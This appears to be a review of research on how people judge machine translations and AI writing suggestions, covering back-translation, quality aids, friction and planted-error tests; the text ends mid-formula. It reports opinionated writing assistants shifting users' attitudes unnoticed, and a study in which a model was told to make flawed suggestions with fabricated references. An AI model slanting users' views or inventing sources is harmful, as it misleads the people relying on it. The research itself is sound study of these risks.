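The Spanish word "chicas" can mean "girls" or "small", which probably explains why girls appeared. The two errors of meaning used the same bad translation and differed only in the pictures, so the researchers could separate the mistake from its consequences.

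Whether visitors noticed an error depended on how much Spanish they said they knew.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed errors of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No |
| None | 63 | No | No |

"Noticed" means the group rated the faulty translations reliably lower than the correct ones, so some individuals may have done better or worse than their group. The result for visitors with no Spanish is surprising, because native English speakers had spotted the fluency errors from the English alone when the researchers prepared the materials. Only about 21 visitors without Spanish would have seen fluency errors, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It's also possible that someone who knows no Spanish can't tell whether "aol" is a mistake or a local word the tool left alone.

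Misleading errors made visitors with no Spanish or some Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, while highly proficient visitors did as well as with correct translations. In the researchers' statistical model, a misleading error cut the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth, which would take someone who is normally right 90% of the time down to 50%. Yet visitors were about as confident with faulty translations as with correct ones.

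Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they "do not know what else to do", rather than because they trusted them. The confidence ratings support this, since visitors who knew less Spanish were less sure of their choices but still followed the English. However, they had to pick a picture and couldn't ask a Spanish speaker or answer "I don't know", so following the English was the sensible choice. The study can't show whether they would have relied on the translations as much if they could have asked for help.

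Finding out that they had chosen wrongly affected people only slightly. At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the tool again from 1 to 5, averaging 3.00 after seeing harmless errors of meaning and 2.90 after seeing misleading ones. Fluency errors lowered the average to 2.81, although they hadn't pointed anyone to the wrong picture. Visitors who had seen misleading errors were also more likely to say that they had compared the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those without good Spanish choose correctly.

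The way people test a translation tool can also lead them to overrate it. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes how users of the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu tried out its new translation feature. They often gave it codes and symbols whose meaning they already knew, so they could check the answer. Many were impressed, but a tool that decodes these correctly may still mistranslate ordinary text, such as a letter from a landlord.

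### When readers can pay for a better translation

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants could listen to short French passages and saw a machine translation of each sentence. They could accept each translation or replace it with a professional one, an option the museum visitors lacked. A program then used the resulting text to answer a multiple-choice question. Participants earned up to 12 points if it answered correctly, with a deduction for each sentence they had replaced, and lost six if it answered wrongly. In 11 of the 16 passages, the machine translation contained an error that led the program to the wrong answer.

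People with intermediate French improved the most over the 16 passages. Those with basic French hardly learned where the tool failed, and tended to replace more sentences to be safe. Participants learned fairly easily to spot incomplete or unnatural sentences and misheard words. They had the most trouble learning that the tool did worse on some topics, such as sport.

The researchers also gave a third of the participants a transcript of the French, and another third the translation with suspected errors highlighted.

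| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Suspected errors highlighted | 70.0% | 38.5 |

The highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced whatever the program had marked, and each replacement reduced their score. That could still be worthwhile for a medical letter, where an error would be worse than the expense of an extra translation. A real tool would probably mark errors less accurately, since this one could compare the translation with a correct English version. The transcript seemed to help mainly those with intermediate French, who may read the language better than they understand it by ear. These comparisons are tentative because only four to seven people at each level of French received each kind of help.

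### Four aids for sending a translation

A sender can't look for odd phrases in a text she can't read, so she needs other evidence. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared four aids meant to provide it. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translated sentences, participants decided whether it was safe to share as is or needed review by a bilingual person (which some rules require anyway). They answered first without help and then with one of the aids. The analysis covers 72 people, 18 for each aid.

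- Error highlights: a quality estimation model, which is a program that predicts how good a translation is without seeing a correct one, coloured suspect words in the Spanish as minor, major or critical errors.
- Model explanation: the language model Llama 3 70B received both texts and assessed the translation in a few English sentences.
- Back-translation: Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English, so that participants could compare it with the original.
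- Question table: Llama 3 wrote questions about the English original. It answered them once from the original and once from the back-translation, and the table showed the two answers side by side.

One sentence in the researchers' instructions to the model shows how the table works: "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold." The model first received a list of the separate facts in the sentence and wrote questions to cover them. Suppose the Spanish wrongly says "muy graves" (very severe) instead of "muy leves" (very mild). The back-translation would then read "Some patients have very severe symptoms, similar to a cold", and the participant would see this:

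| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of symptoms do some patients have? | Very mild symptoms | Very severe symptoms | Blue (different) |
| What are the symptoms similar to? | A cold | A cold | Orange (same) |

The participant doesn't have to compare two whole sentences, because the table shows which fact changed. But all the questions come from the original. If the Spanish had added "so they do not need a doctor", there might be no question about doctors, and both rows could be orange. A plain back-translation would probably reveal the added advice.

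### How much the aids helped

Five bilingual annotators judged which translations were safe, and the researchers then chose ten safe and ten unsafe ones. The table shows the share of correct decisions with and without each aid, and how many of each group's 360 decisions changed for better or worse.

| Aid | Correct without it | Correct with it | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
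|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 52 | 36 (10%) |
| Model explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 69 | 48 (13%) |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 68 | 26 (7%) |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68 | 28 (8%) |

People with the question table did best, but they had also done best without it. Back-translation improved accuracy by 11 percentage points, about as much as the table did, and the difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not statistically reliable. No group judged the translations a second time without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. This matters most for the highlights, whose effect was too small to rule out chance.

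The model explanation corrected as many wrong decisions as back-translation did, but it also led people to reverse 48 right ones, nearly twice as many as back-translation. In 31 of those cases, people came to distrust a safe translation. They couldn't check the model's criticism against the Spanish, whereas a back-translation gave them something to compare with the original. They still rated the explanation as helpful as back-translation and the question table (4.39 out of 5 for all three).

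The highlighted words were in Spanish, which the participants couldn't read. One complained that "it doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". Highlighting may be enough for a sender who can ask a bilingual colleague about the word, but a sender working alone learns only that something might be wrong.

All four groups were better at recognising safe translations than unsafe ones.

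| | Correct on safe translations | Correct on unsafe translations |
|---|---|---|
| Without an aid (all groups) | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Model explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without help, people judged unsafe translations no better than chance. Even with the question table, they approved almost a third. The explanation helped people catch unsafe translations nearly as well as the table did, but it also led them to send more of the safe ones for review.

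In ordinary use, far fewer than half of a tool's translations would be unsafe. If people judged 100 translations with the question table at the same rates, and ten were unsafe, they would send three unsafe ones and hold back about 14 safe ones. Someone who approved everything would make 90 correct decisions instead of about 83, but would send all ten unsafe ones. The better approach depends on how much harm an error could do and how easily the sender can find a bilingual reviewer.

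The researchers had planted the errors in correct translations, mostly by changing, removing or adding something important. For the unsafe translations, on average four out of five bilingual annotators chose the majority answer. Llama 3 is old now, and a current model would probably explain errors better and raise fewer false alarms. Its users would still have no direct way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

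### Counting confidence as well as accuracy

Ki and colleagues also measured whether people were sure of themselves at the right times, using confidence-weighted accuracy. They took this measure from Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, who had borrowed it from research on testing. For each decision, a person rates her confidence, c, from 1 to 5. She scores +c/5 if the decision is right and −c/5 if it is wrong, and her result is the average:

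confidence-weighted accuracy = (sum of c/5 for right decisions − sum of c/5 for wrong decisions) ÷ number of decisions

The result ranges from −1 (always wrong and fully confident) to 1 (always right and fully confident). Someone who gets 15 of 20 translations right, with a confidence of 4 throughout, scores (15 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.8) ÷ 20 = 0.40. If her confidence had been 1 for the five she got wrong, she would score 0.55. The difference matters because a person who doubts her bad decisions may ask someone before acting on them.

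People scored 0.49 with the question table, 0.39 with back-translation, 0.35 with the explanation and 0.24 with the highlights. Without an aid, they scored 0.02 on unsafe translations, which means their confidence in those cases was almost useless.

Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise her score on this measure just by feeling more confident about every decision. At 70% accuracy, someone who always rates her confidence 3 scores 0.24, while someone who makes the same decisions but always rates it 5 scores 0.40. A study that reports a gain in this score should therefore report plain accuracy too.

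### How back-translation misleads

Back-translation is the easiest of the four aids to get, since most translation tools can reverse direction with one click. But it can make a translation look better or worse than it is.

Suppose a shopkeeper's English notice reads "We do not accept returns if the seal is broken", and a tool translates "seal" as "foca", the Spanish word for the animal. Translating "foca" back into English gives "seal", so the back-translation looks perfect. Using a different tool to translate back wouldn't help, because "seal" is the correct translation of "foca". Current tools are unlikely to make this mistake, but the same can happen with any word that has two meanings. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of instruction manuals for farm machinery, mentions an early example in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back intact.

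Translating the text back can also hide an error by correcting it to what the writer probably meant, and it can hide problems of tone. Spanish has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and both come back into English as "you". A tenant could therefore address her landlord like a close friend without knowing it.

Back-translation can cause false alarms because the second translation can introduce its own errors. In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, a past-tense sentence told patients that they were in hospital because they had passed out after staff put in an IV line. Translated into Chinese and back, it became "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs don't mark tense as English verbs do, so "are" and "lose" could appear even if the Chinese was correct. A doctor who reads only English can't tell which translation produced the odd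 phrase "vein injection".

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) measures how often back-translation raises false alarms and how often it misses errors, though with a program rather than a person comparing the texts. The researchers translated 3,000 passages from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English and back. The program measured how much of the original wording had survived, and the researchers looked at the 600 translations with the worst results. Of these, 139 had major errors and 461 did not. The other 2,400 translations included about 68 major errors. A simpler check that didn't need back-translation found 147 errors, slightly more than the 139 found with it.

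Newer models seem less likely to repair errors when translating back. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that strong models usually reproduced awkward phrasing when told to translate faithfully. Round-trip quality also closely matched users' preferences across six model variants. But a method that ranks models well can still be unreliable for a single message, and *INVAR-Agri* reports that round-trip scores have matched human ratings only weakly for single sentences. Skorobogat and colleagues also found that open models scored above 88 out of 100 on round trips through widely used languages but below 50 through languages with few resources, so back-translation is least reliable for the people who most need a check.

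Even an accurate back-translation helps only if the sender can understand the differences it shows. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 English speakers an original text and an English version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. Some saw a version that was easy to read but lost much of the content, and others saw one that kept more of it. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words, the difference was only 0.02.

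The researchers collected ratings of the two versions at different times and asked only about overall quality, so some participants may have noticed missing content and still preferred an easier text. But the result suggests writing short, plain sentences before translating them, as a precaution, because they are easier to compare and leave less room for unnoticed errors.

### Web forms and hospital instructions

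Earlier studies of back-translation seem to disagree about whether it helps. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in Czech or Estonian web forms with text such as a special request to a hotel. Participants could reword their English until they were happy with the translation. They saw a back-translation, alone or with other aids, in only some of the 2,486 completed tasks. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian then rated the results.

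Back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but ratings of overall quality rose by less than 0.1, which was not statistically reliable. Confidence and quality were only weakly correlated in general (0.14).

Rewording the English sometimes helped. The system had translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech for "Englishman", and a participant fixed this by writing "English language". But when another participant replaced "if my ID has expired" with "if my ID is out of date", the new Czech suggested that the card was old-fashioned. An English speaker could easily miss that mistake in a back-translation, because "outdated" looks close to "out of date".

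Mehandru and colleagues showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, translated into Chinese by Google Translate. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They judged every sentence first without help and then again with either a back-translation or a quality estimate in words, such as "retains most of the meaning of the source". Bilingual physicians had already found 13 of the translations inadequate and rated the risk each one posed.

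The table gives the share of physicians who correctly withheld some of the bad translations.

| Original instruction (shortened) | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with one week of a third | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start taking two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
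| Drink fluids to stay hydrated today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin for pain | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was much better at exposing the dangerous errors. The Chinese translation of the first instruction gave the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure", and nonsense like this is likely to look strange when translated back into English. The quality estimates were often too high. Two of the nine translations with at least moderate risk were rated as consistent with the original, and a doctor could reasonably take the rating "retains most of the meaning" as good enough.

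Back-translation barely changed the physicians' overall confidence-weighted accuracy (0.09, against 0.08 without it), while quality estimates raised it from 0.11 to 0.20. Physicians with quality estimates did better on the adequate translations, and those with back-translations did better on the inadequate ones. Odd English in the back-translations may have made physicians more suspicious of every translation, so they withheld harmless ones as well as dangerous ones. In a hospital, that may be acceptable if an interpreter is available to help with the translations they withhold.

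The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Most translations in Zouhar and colleagues' web forms were already good, averaging above 4 out of 5, so back-translation had few serious errors to reveal. Their study also measured whether people could produce a better translation, which is harder than rejecting a bad one. Mehandru and colleagues chose sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. An earlier audit they cite found errors that could cause significant harm in 8% of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions and 2% of its Spanish ones. Back-translation therefore seems most useful for catching gross errors before an important message goes out. A back-translation that looks fine should make the sender only a little more confident.

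### Finding out what the recipient understood

A sender can also learn about a translation from the person who reads it. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had 174 people read English requests aloud, such as asking a pharmacist for medicine or booking a taxi. A speech translation system turned each request into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered up to ten questions about it, and a bilingual person marked the answers.

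The senders, who didn't speak Portuguese, rated how usable each translation seemed, first after seeing only the translation and again after seeing how well the recipient had understood it. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Senders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans, native English speakers | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Black Americans, native English speakers | 3.68 | 3.48 |
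| Hindi speakers with English as a second language | 3.76 | 3.35 |

As senders learned which messages had worked, their ratings fell in every group and became more varied. The Hindi speakers' ratings dropped most, probably because the systems had translated their speech less well. They couldn't have known this from the Portuguese, and at first they rated their translations slightly higher than the Black Americans rated theirs.

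The recipients' answers predicted the senders' final ratings better than standard automatic quality scores did, as expected, because the senders had just seen those answers. This check has the advantage of testing the message itself on a real reader, without relying on a second machine translation to represent the first.

Most senders have no one bilingual to check the translation, but they can ask the recipient to repeat the important details. The tenant could end her message about the heating by asking the landlord what he will repair and on which day. His reply will also reach her through a translation tool, and he may just copy her words. But if he answers that someone will come on Tuesday to look at the oven, she'll know to try again.

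## Stopping automatic acceptance

Example sentences and back-translations help only if people stop to consider an edit, and some say they don't. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Mujeeb and colleagues in which 35% of 156 Pakistani students reported accepting AI suggestions for their academic English without evaluating them.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Exploring English for academic purposes learners’ engagement with ChatGPT-4*, recorded the screens of eight learners in China with upper-intermediate or better English while they revised essays. One learner, Sara, said she had paid for a premium subscription and clicked "accept, accept" for everything. She called the process meaningless because she would make the same mistakes in her next essay. She accepted 24 of the 26 suggestions she received.

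Sara wasn't typical of the group. Five of the eight compared suggestions with what they already knew, and one refused to replace a dash with a colon because sample essays on an official website used dashes. Still, all eight accepted more suggestions than they rejected, for a total of 246 accepted out of 316.

Such counts don't measure how carefully anyone judged the suggestions. The student who defended his dash had also written that high pay would let him give his family "nice birthday presents". ChatGPT called "nice" vague and proposed "thoughtful birthday gifts". His recorded comment was "Accepted." But a thoughtful gift doesn't have to be expensive, so the new wording weakens his point about pay.

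Other learners ignore much of what a tool suggests. According to *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, learners often adopt only about half of automated suggestions, and in one study they corrected about 57% of the errors Grammarly flagged.

### Why people accept without judging

Some people accept a suggestion because they believe the AI's judgment is better than their own. The translation students in *Navigating AI feedback in translation training* almost always accepted an AI's corrections of grammar and spelling, where they assumed it was highly competent. One compared it to having "a super spell-checker and grammar guru looking over my shoulder". That trust is sensible for a missing plural "-s", but it becomes risky when a suggestion depends on information the AI doesn't have, such as what the writer meant to say.

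Even someone who doubts the machine may not want to check every suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom think through each piece of AI advice, because it takes effort, and instead decide whether to follow the system based on a general impression of how good it is.

Effort can also lead people to reject suggestions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback*, studied 45 computer science students who were encouraged to ask ChatGPT for corrections to a report. When they rejected feedback on language form, the main reason was the effort they expected it to take. *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction* also describes students who make the easy surface changes and avoid advice about structure or argument. Ignoring a suggestion is easier than rewriting a paragraph by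 hand, but when the software will do the rewriting, the easiest response is to accept.

Many tools now offer to apply all their suggested edits at once. Tao and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which a chatbot lists its revisions and asks whether to apply them all, sometimes adding "just say the word". The user can accept everything with one reply, but must judge and act on each item to choose among them. Daily Nous' *Grammarly Is a Cheating Machine* (2026) describes a tool that looks online for a professor's grading criteria, predicts the paper's grade, suggests changes and applies them with one click.

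If this offer were the main cause of automatic acceptance, designers could solve much of the problem by giving each suggestion its own buttons. Tao and colleagues expected separate buttons to help and tested them.

### Requiring a reason for each decision

The experiment took place in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching methods. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions sound and four flawed, and they mixed the two kinds. They checked a sample of 152 suggestions and found that all those meant to be flawed had the intended flaw, but five of those meant to be sound also had problems.

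The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of responding to suggestions. The first group could accept all the suggestions, reject all of them, or choose some. The second had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. The third also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Writing a reason is a form of friction, a deliberate extra step before a person can accept a suggestion.

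| | All, none or some | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | – | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | – | 81% | 86% |

The first column is incomplete because a technical fault prevented students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. Their choice of "some" is still usable, but the researchers couldn't analyse which suggestions they would have taken.

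Separate buttons for each edit made almost no difference to how many students accepted everything. Students who used the separate buttons to accept everything spent a median of 53 seconds on all eight decisions, or about seven seconds each. However, the "all, none or some" group could explicitly choose to accept only some edits. A chatbot that asks only whether to apply everything may make people more likely to accept than this version did.

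Requiring students to give a reason cut their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points and did not reliably change their acceptance of sound ones. So students became more selective rather than simply rejecting more. The share who accepted all eight suggestions also fell, from 31% to 16%, but this result was less certain (p = .068).

It isn't clear why the requirement worked. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took about five minutes and those who only clicked took two, so the extra time alone might have helped. Being asked for a reason may also hint that something is wrong with the suggestions. Tao and colleagues reply that general suspicion should have made students reject more sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. To rule out the effect of time, they propose a comparison group that writes a similar amount about something other than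 the suggestion's quality.

The 65% and 41% figures are also poor estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. The activity was ungraded, so students had little to lose by accepting a bad suggestion.

### What the students wrote

Acceptance fell reliably for each of the four flaws. The evidence for a drop was strongest for the invented theory (p = .002) and weakest for the invalid inference (p = .026), but these p-values are weak evidence of where the requirement helped most. Students' reasons for rejecting the flawed suggestions are more informative.

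| Flawed suggestion | Main reasons for rejecting it (number of students) |
|---|---|
| Fabricated or misapplied theory, with fictitious references | It contradicted or didn't fit their argument (24); the theory or references were wrong (14) |
| Irrelevant source of data | It was outside the proposal's topic or scope (20) |
| Invalid inference from possible results | The logic was faulty (22); it was unnecessary (8) |
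| Wrong genre, with the hypothesis placed after a long background section | It was unnecessary (12); proposals have a different structure (9); it would weaken the text (9); it didn't fit the task (8) |

Of the 64 students who wrote reasons, only 14 identified a factual problem with the theory. Some had tried to verify it, including one who wrote that "the journal name itself sounds fabricated". Others knew enough about learning to see that the claim was wrong, and others were unsure and held back until they could read more.

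Eighteen students objected only that the theory didn't support their side. "Why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" one asked. They were right to reject the suggestion, but the same reasoning might lead them to reject a genuine counterargument that would improve the proposal. Their rejections still count as successes in the acceptance rates.

Students often gave no more reason for accepting flawed suggestions than "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some applied a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice", without asking whether this evidence belonged in this proposal. Others repeated the suggestion's stated benefit, that it would improve the flow. Students who accepted all eight suggestions usually wrote short, superficial reasons and sometimes pasted in the same one several times, so giving a written reason can evidently be almost as automatic as clicking a button.

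### Subject knowledge is not language skill

All four flaws tested students' knowledge of their subject and of research proposals, not their English. A fabricated theory, for example, is false however well it is written. The wrong-genre suggestion came closest to testing language because it concerned what readers of a proposal expect, but it involved the order of the sections rather than the wording. The study also didn't compare native speakers with second-language writers.

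We therefore can't assume that the fall from 65% to 41% would also occur when someone is judging a preposition or the tone of an email. A student who has to justify adding a dataset can compare it with her own topic, but if the shopkeeper had to justify "unless" in her returns notice, she might write "sounds more professional" and accept it.

Having to give reasons could make some language decisions worse. The man who doubted "apply for leave" had a thoughtful reason for rejecting the phrase, and writing that reason down could have made him more confident in his mistake.

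Asking a second-language writer what the new sentence means might work better. The shopkeeper could answer in her first language and compare the answer with her policy, but she would notice the reversal only if she understood "unless". None of the experiments described here tested this kind of prompt.

The closest evidence from language learners is a 2026 study by Alshehri and colleagues, which Tao and colleagues summarise. Saudi learners of English kept logs of the AI output they consulted, what they accepted or rejected, and why. Their writing became more fluent, and they reported thinking more critically. But they had also been taught a method of working with AI, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing down their reasons. It also didn't measure how learners responded to individual suggestions.

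### Deciding first, waiting and answering questions

Tao and colleagues took the idea of friction from an experiment by Buçinca's team, who had borrowed it from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in about a quarter of the meals.

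Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Results for these three kinds of friction didn't differ reliably, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice on what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
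| Made the best complete swap, over all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Friction reduced the damage from bad advice, but people would still have done much better on those meals with no advice. It also didn't improve overall results across all the meals. On the complete swap, where people also had to pick the best replacement, they followed wrong advice 30% of the time without friction and 26% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

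Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the dislike seems fairly mild. People found the versions with friction more complex than those without it (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they were not reliably less willing to use them often. People who trusted or liked the system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

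Making a choice before seeing an AI's answer doesn't prevent people from changing it. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how often they would have followed the AI if they had seen its answer first.

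A writer decides first by correcting her draft before running the tool, as some of the doctoral students did with Grammarly. She can't do this for a translation into a language she doesn't read. A delay has the same limit, because the extra time helps only if she can form an opinion while she waits.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions meant to stop people from automatically accepting AI output. In the study, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan of the steps it would take and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third answered both kinds. A control group answered neither.

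The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding, but users considered the "what if" questions more helpful. Gadala and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what people preferred and what worked when they tested spell-checker settings. Combining the two sets of questions may not have helped, and may even have been harmful.

Questions about a plan could suit a second-language writer, because the plan can be written in simple words or in her own language. If the plan for the tenant's message to her landlord included "warn that rent will be withheld", she would see that the AI had assumed too much, without having to judge any finished English. But a sensible plan can still lead to a rude sentence, which she would have to notice herself.

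### General warnings and slanted suggestions

A general warning is the easiest form of friction to add, and it is already common. Everyone in Tao's experiment saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, and nearly a third of those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. The study had no comparison group without the note, so it can't show whether the note had any effect, but it does show that such a note is far from sufficient. A warning attached to a particular edit, like InkSync's, at least shows the user which edit to check.

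Warnings have also failed when the suggestions carry a slant. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to favour one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. Most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The effect was stronger than when people simply read the same suggestions as fixed text, which suggests that writing with the suggestions adds to their influence. But Scientific American reported that even people who used none of the suggested text shifted,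 so rejecting every suggestion doesn't fully protect a writer. Warning people beforehand or telling them afterwards didn't reliably reduce the shift, although the researchers had modelled these messages on ones in real AI applications, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. These assistants completed people's sentences as they wrote. A tool that edits a finished draft may have less influence, since the writer has already worked out her view.

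### When the reviewer lacks the knowledge

The main objection to friction, which Tao and colleagues raise themselves, is that it makes people use what they know but teaches them nothing. If the students who catch a fabricated theory are those who already know the literature, friction will mostly help the well prepared, and the gap between them and everyone else could grow. The study was anonymous, so Tao and colleagues couldn't test this by measuring what students knew beforehand.

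The meal experiment supports the objection. Without AI, people found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals where the advice would have been wrong. With immediate advice, they found it in 8%. Many people evidently had the knowledge but didn't use it. Friction reversed a little under half of that drop, but it could have reversed little if people had known nothing about carbohydrates. By the same reasoning, friction could help a B2 writer who would notice a curt phrase if she stopped to read it, but it can do very little for someone approving a translation into a language she can't read.

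Willingness to think hard may matter as well as knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't. When the advice was wrong, friction raised the first group's share of best complete swaps from 2% to 11%. The second group's share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a reliable increase. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally. So friction seems more likely to help both groups when the question is easy.

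The objection is less convincing when a pause prompts someone to look for the knowledge they lack. The students who tried to verify the theory didn't have to know beforehand that it was invented. A language learner can likewise look up a word or ask a colleague, provided she realises that she doesn't know. Tao's students had to choose between accepting and rejecting, so they could say they didn't know only in the text box. A "not sure" label like InkSync's would have given them another way to say it.

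Steps that slow writers down also have to be used sparingly. Tao's more selective students spent about 37 seconds on each suggestion when they had to write a reason. At that pace, 40 edits would take about 25 minutes, and the reasons would probably get worse towards the end. Some instructors in Australia require 50 to 75 words of justification for every piece of AI output, according to a news article that Tao and colleagues cite. For eight suggestions, that comes to 400 to 600 words, which is longer than the average proposal in Tao's experiment (359 words). It would make more sense to let a writer accept the correction of a missing "-s" with one click and to ask for an explanation only when an edit might change her meaning.

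## Measuring how well a reviewer decides

An organisation that relies on human review can easily count how many edits its reviewers accept, but the count doesn't show whether they accept the right ones. Suppose a tool makes 20 suggestions, of which 18 are good and two are flawed. If one reviewer rejects only the two flawed suggestions and another rejects only two good ones, both have an acceptance rate of 90%, even though the second reviewer has let both flawed edits into the text.

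The acceptance rate can hide differences in how well reviewers judge suggestions. At the rates in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, if 80 of every 100 suggestions were sound, students who only clicked would accept 78 suggestions, 13 of them flawed. Students who also wrote reasons would accept 77, 8 of them flawed.

### Planting flawed edits

To find out whether a person's review adds anything, a team needs edits whose quality it already knows. The test has four steps:

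1. Collect edits that the tool has made to the kind of text the person reviews, and plant some flawed ones among them.
2. Ask a qualified reviewer to label every edit as sound or flawed.
3. Show the person the mixture in the usual display, without the labels, and record each decision.
4. Calculate H, the share of sound edits she accepted, and F, the share of flawed edits she accepted.

Planting flawed edits saves time because good tools make few mistakes. If 2% of a tool's edits are flawed, a reviewer has to judge about 1,000 edits to see 20 flawed ones. Small tests give only rough estimates. Someone who accepts 4 of 10 flawed edits has an F of 0.40, but her true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 69%. If she accepts 16 of 40, the range narrows to between 26% and 55%.

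Mistakes in the labels also distort the result. Of the 76 supposedly sound suggestions that Tao and colleagues checked, five had problems, so a perfect reviewer would have rejected those five and scored an H of 0.93 instead of 1. Ki and colleagues' bilingual annotators agreed only moderately about 40 translations (0.449, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so the researchers used 20 on which agreement was high. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases that reviewers probably find hardest.

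A reviewer may reject a flawed edit without having found the flaw. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed AI responses, some of which contained a planted violation. They named the violation in 38% of the flawed responses. They reported noticing the specific problem in 50%, and at least suspecting something was wrong in 73%. All three figures were lower in a second group, whose AI asked clarifying questions first, but the differences were not reliable. A team can get a stricter measure by asking reviewers to point to the fault.

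Even experts can do badly on such tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the message left something out or got something wrong.

### Telling edits apart and being ready to accept

H and F depend both on how well a reviewer can tell sound edits from flawed ones and on how readily she accepts edits. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two factors. It assumes that each edit gives the reviewer an impression of its quality, and that she accepts the edit if this impression is above some cut-off. Sound edits make a better impression on average, but some flawed edits look better than some sound ones.

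If the impressions of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the reviewer:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

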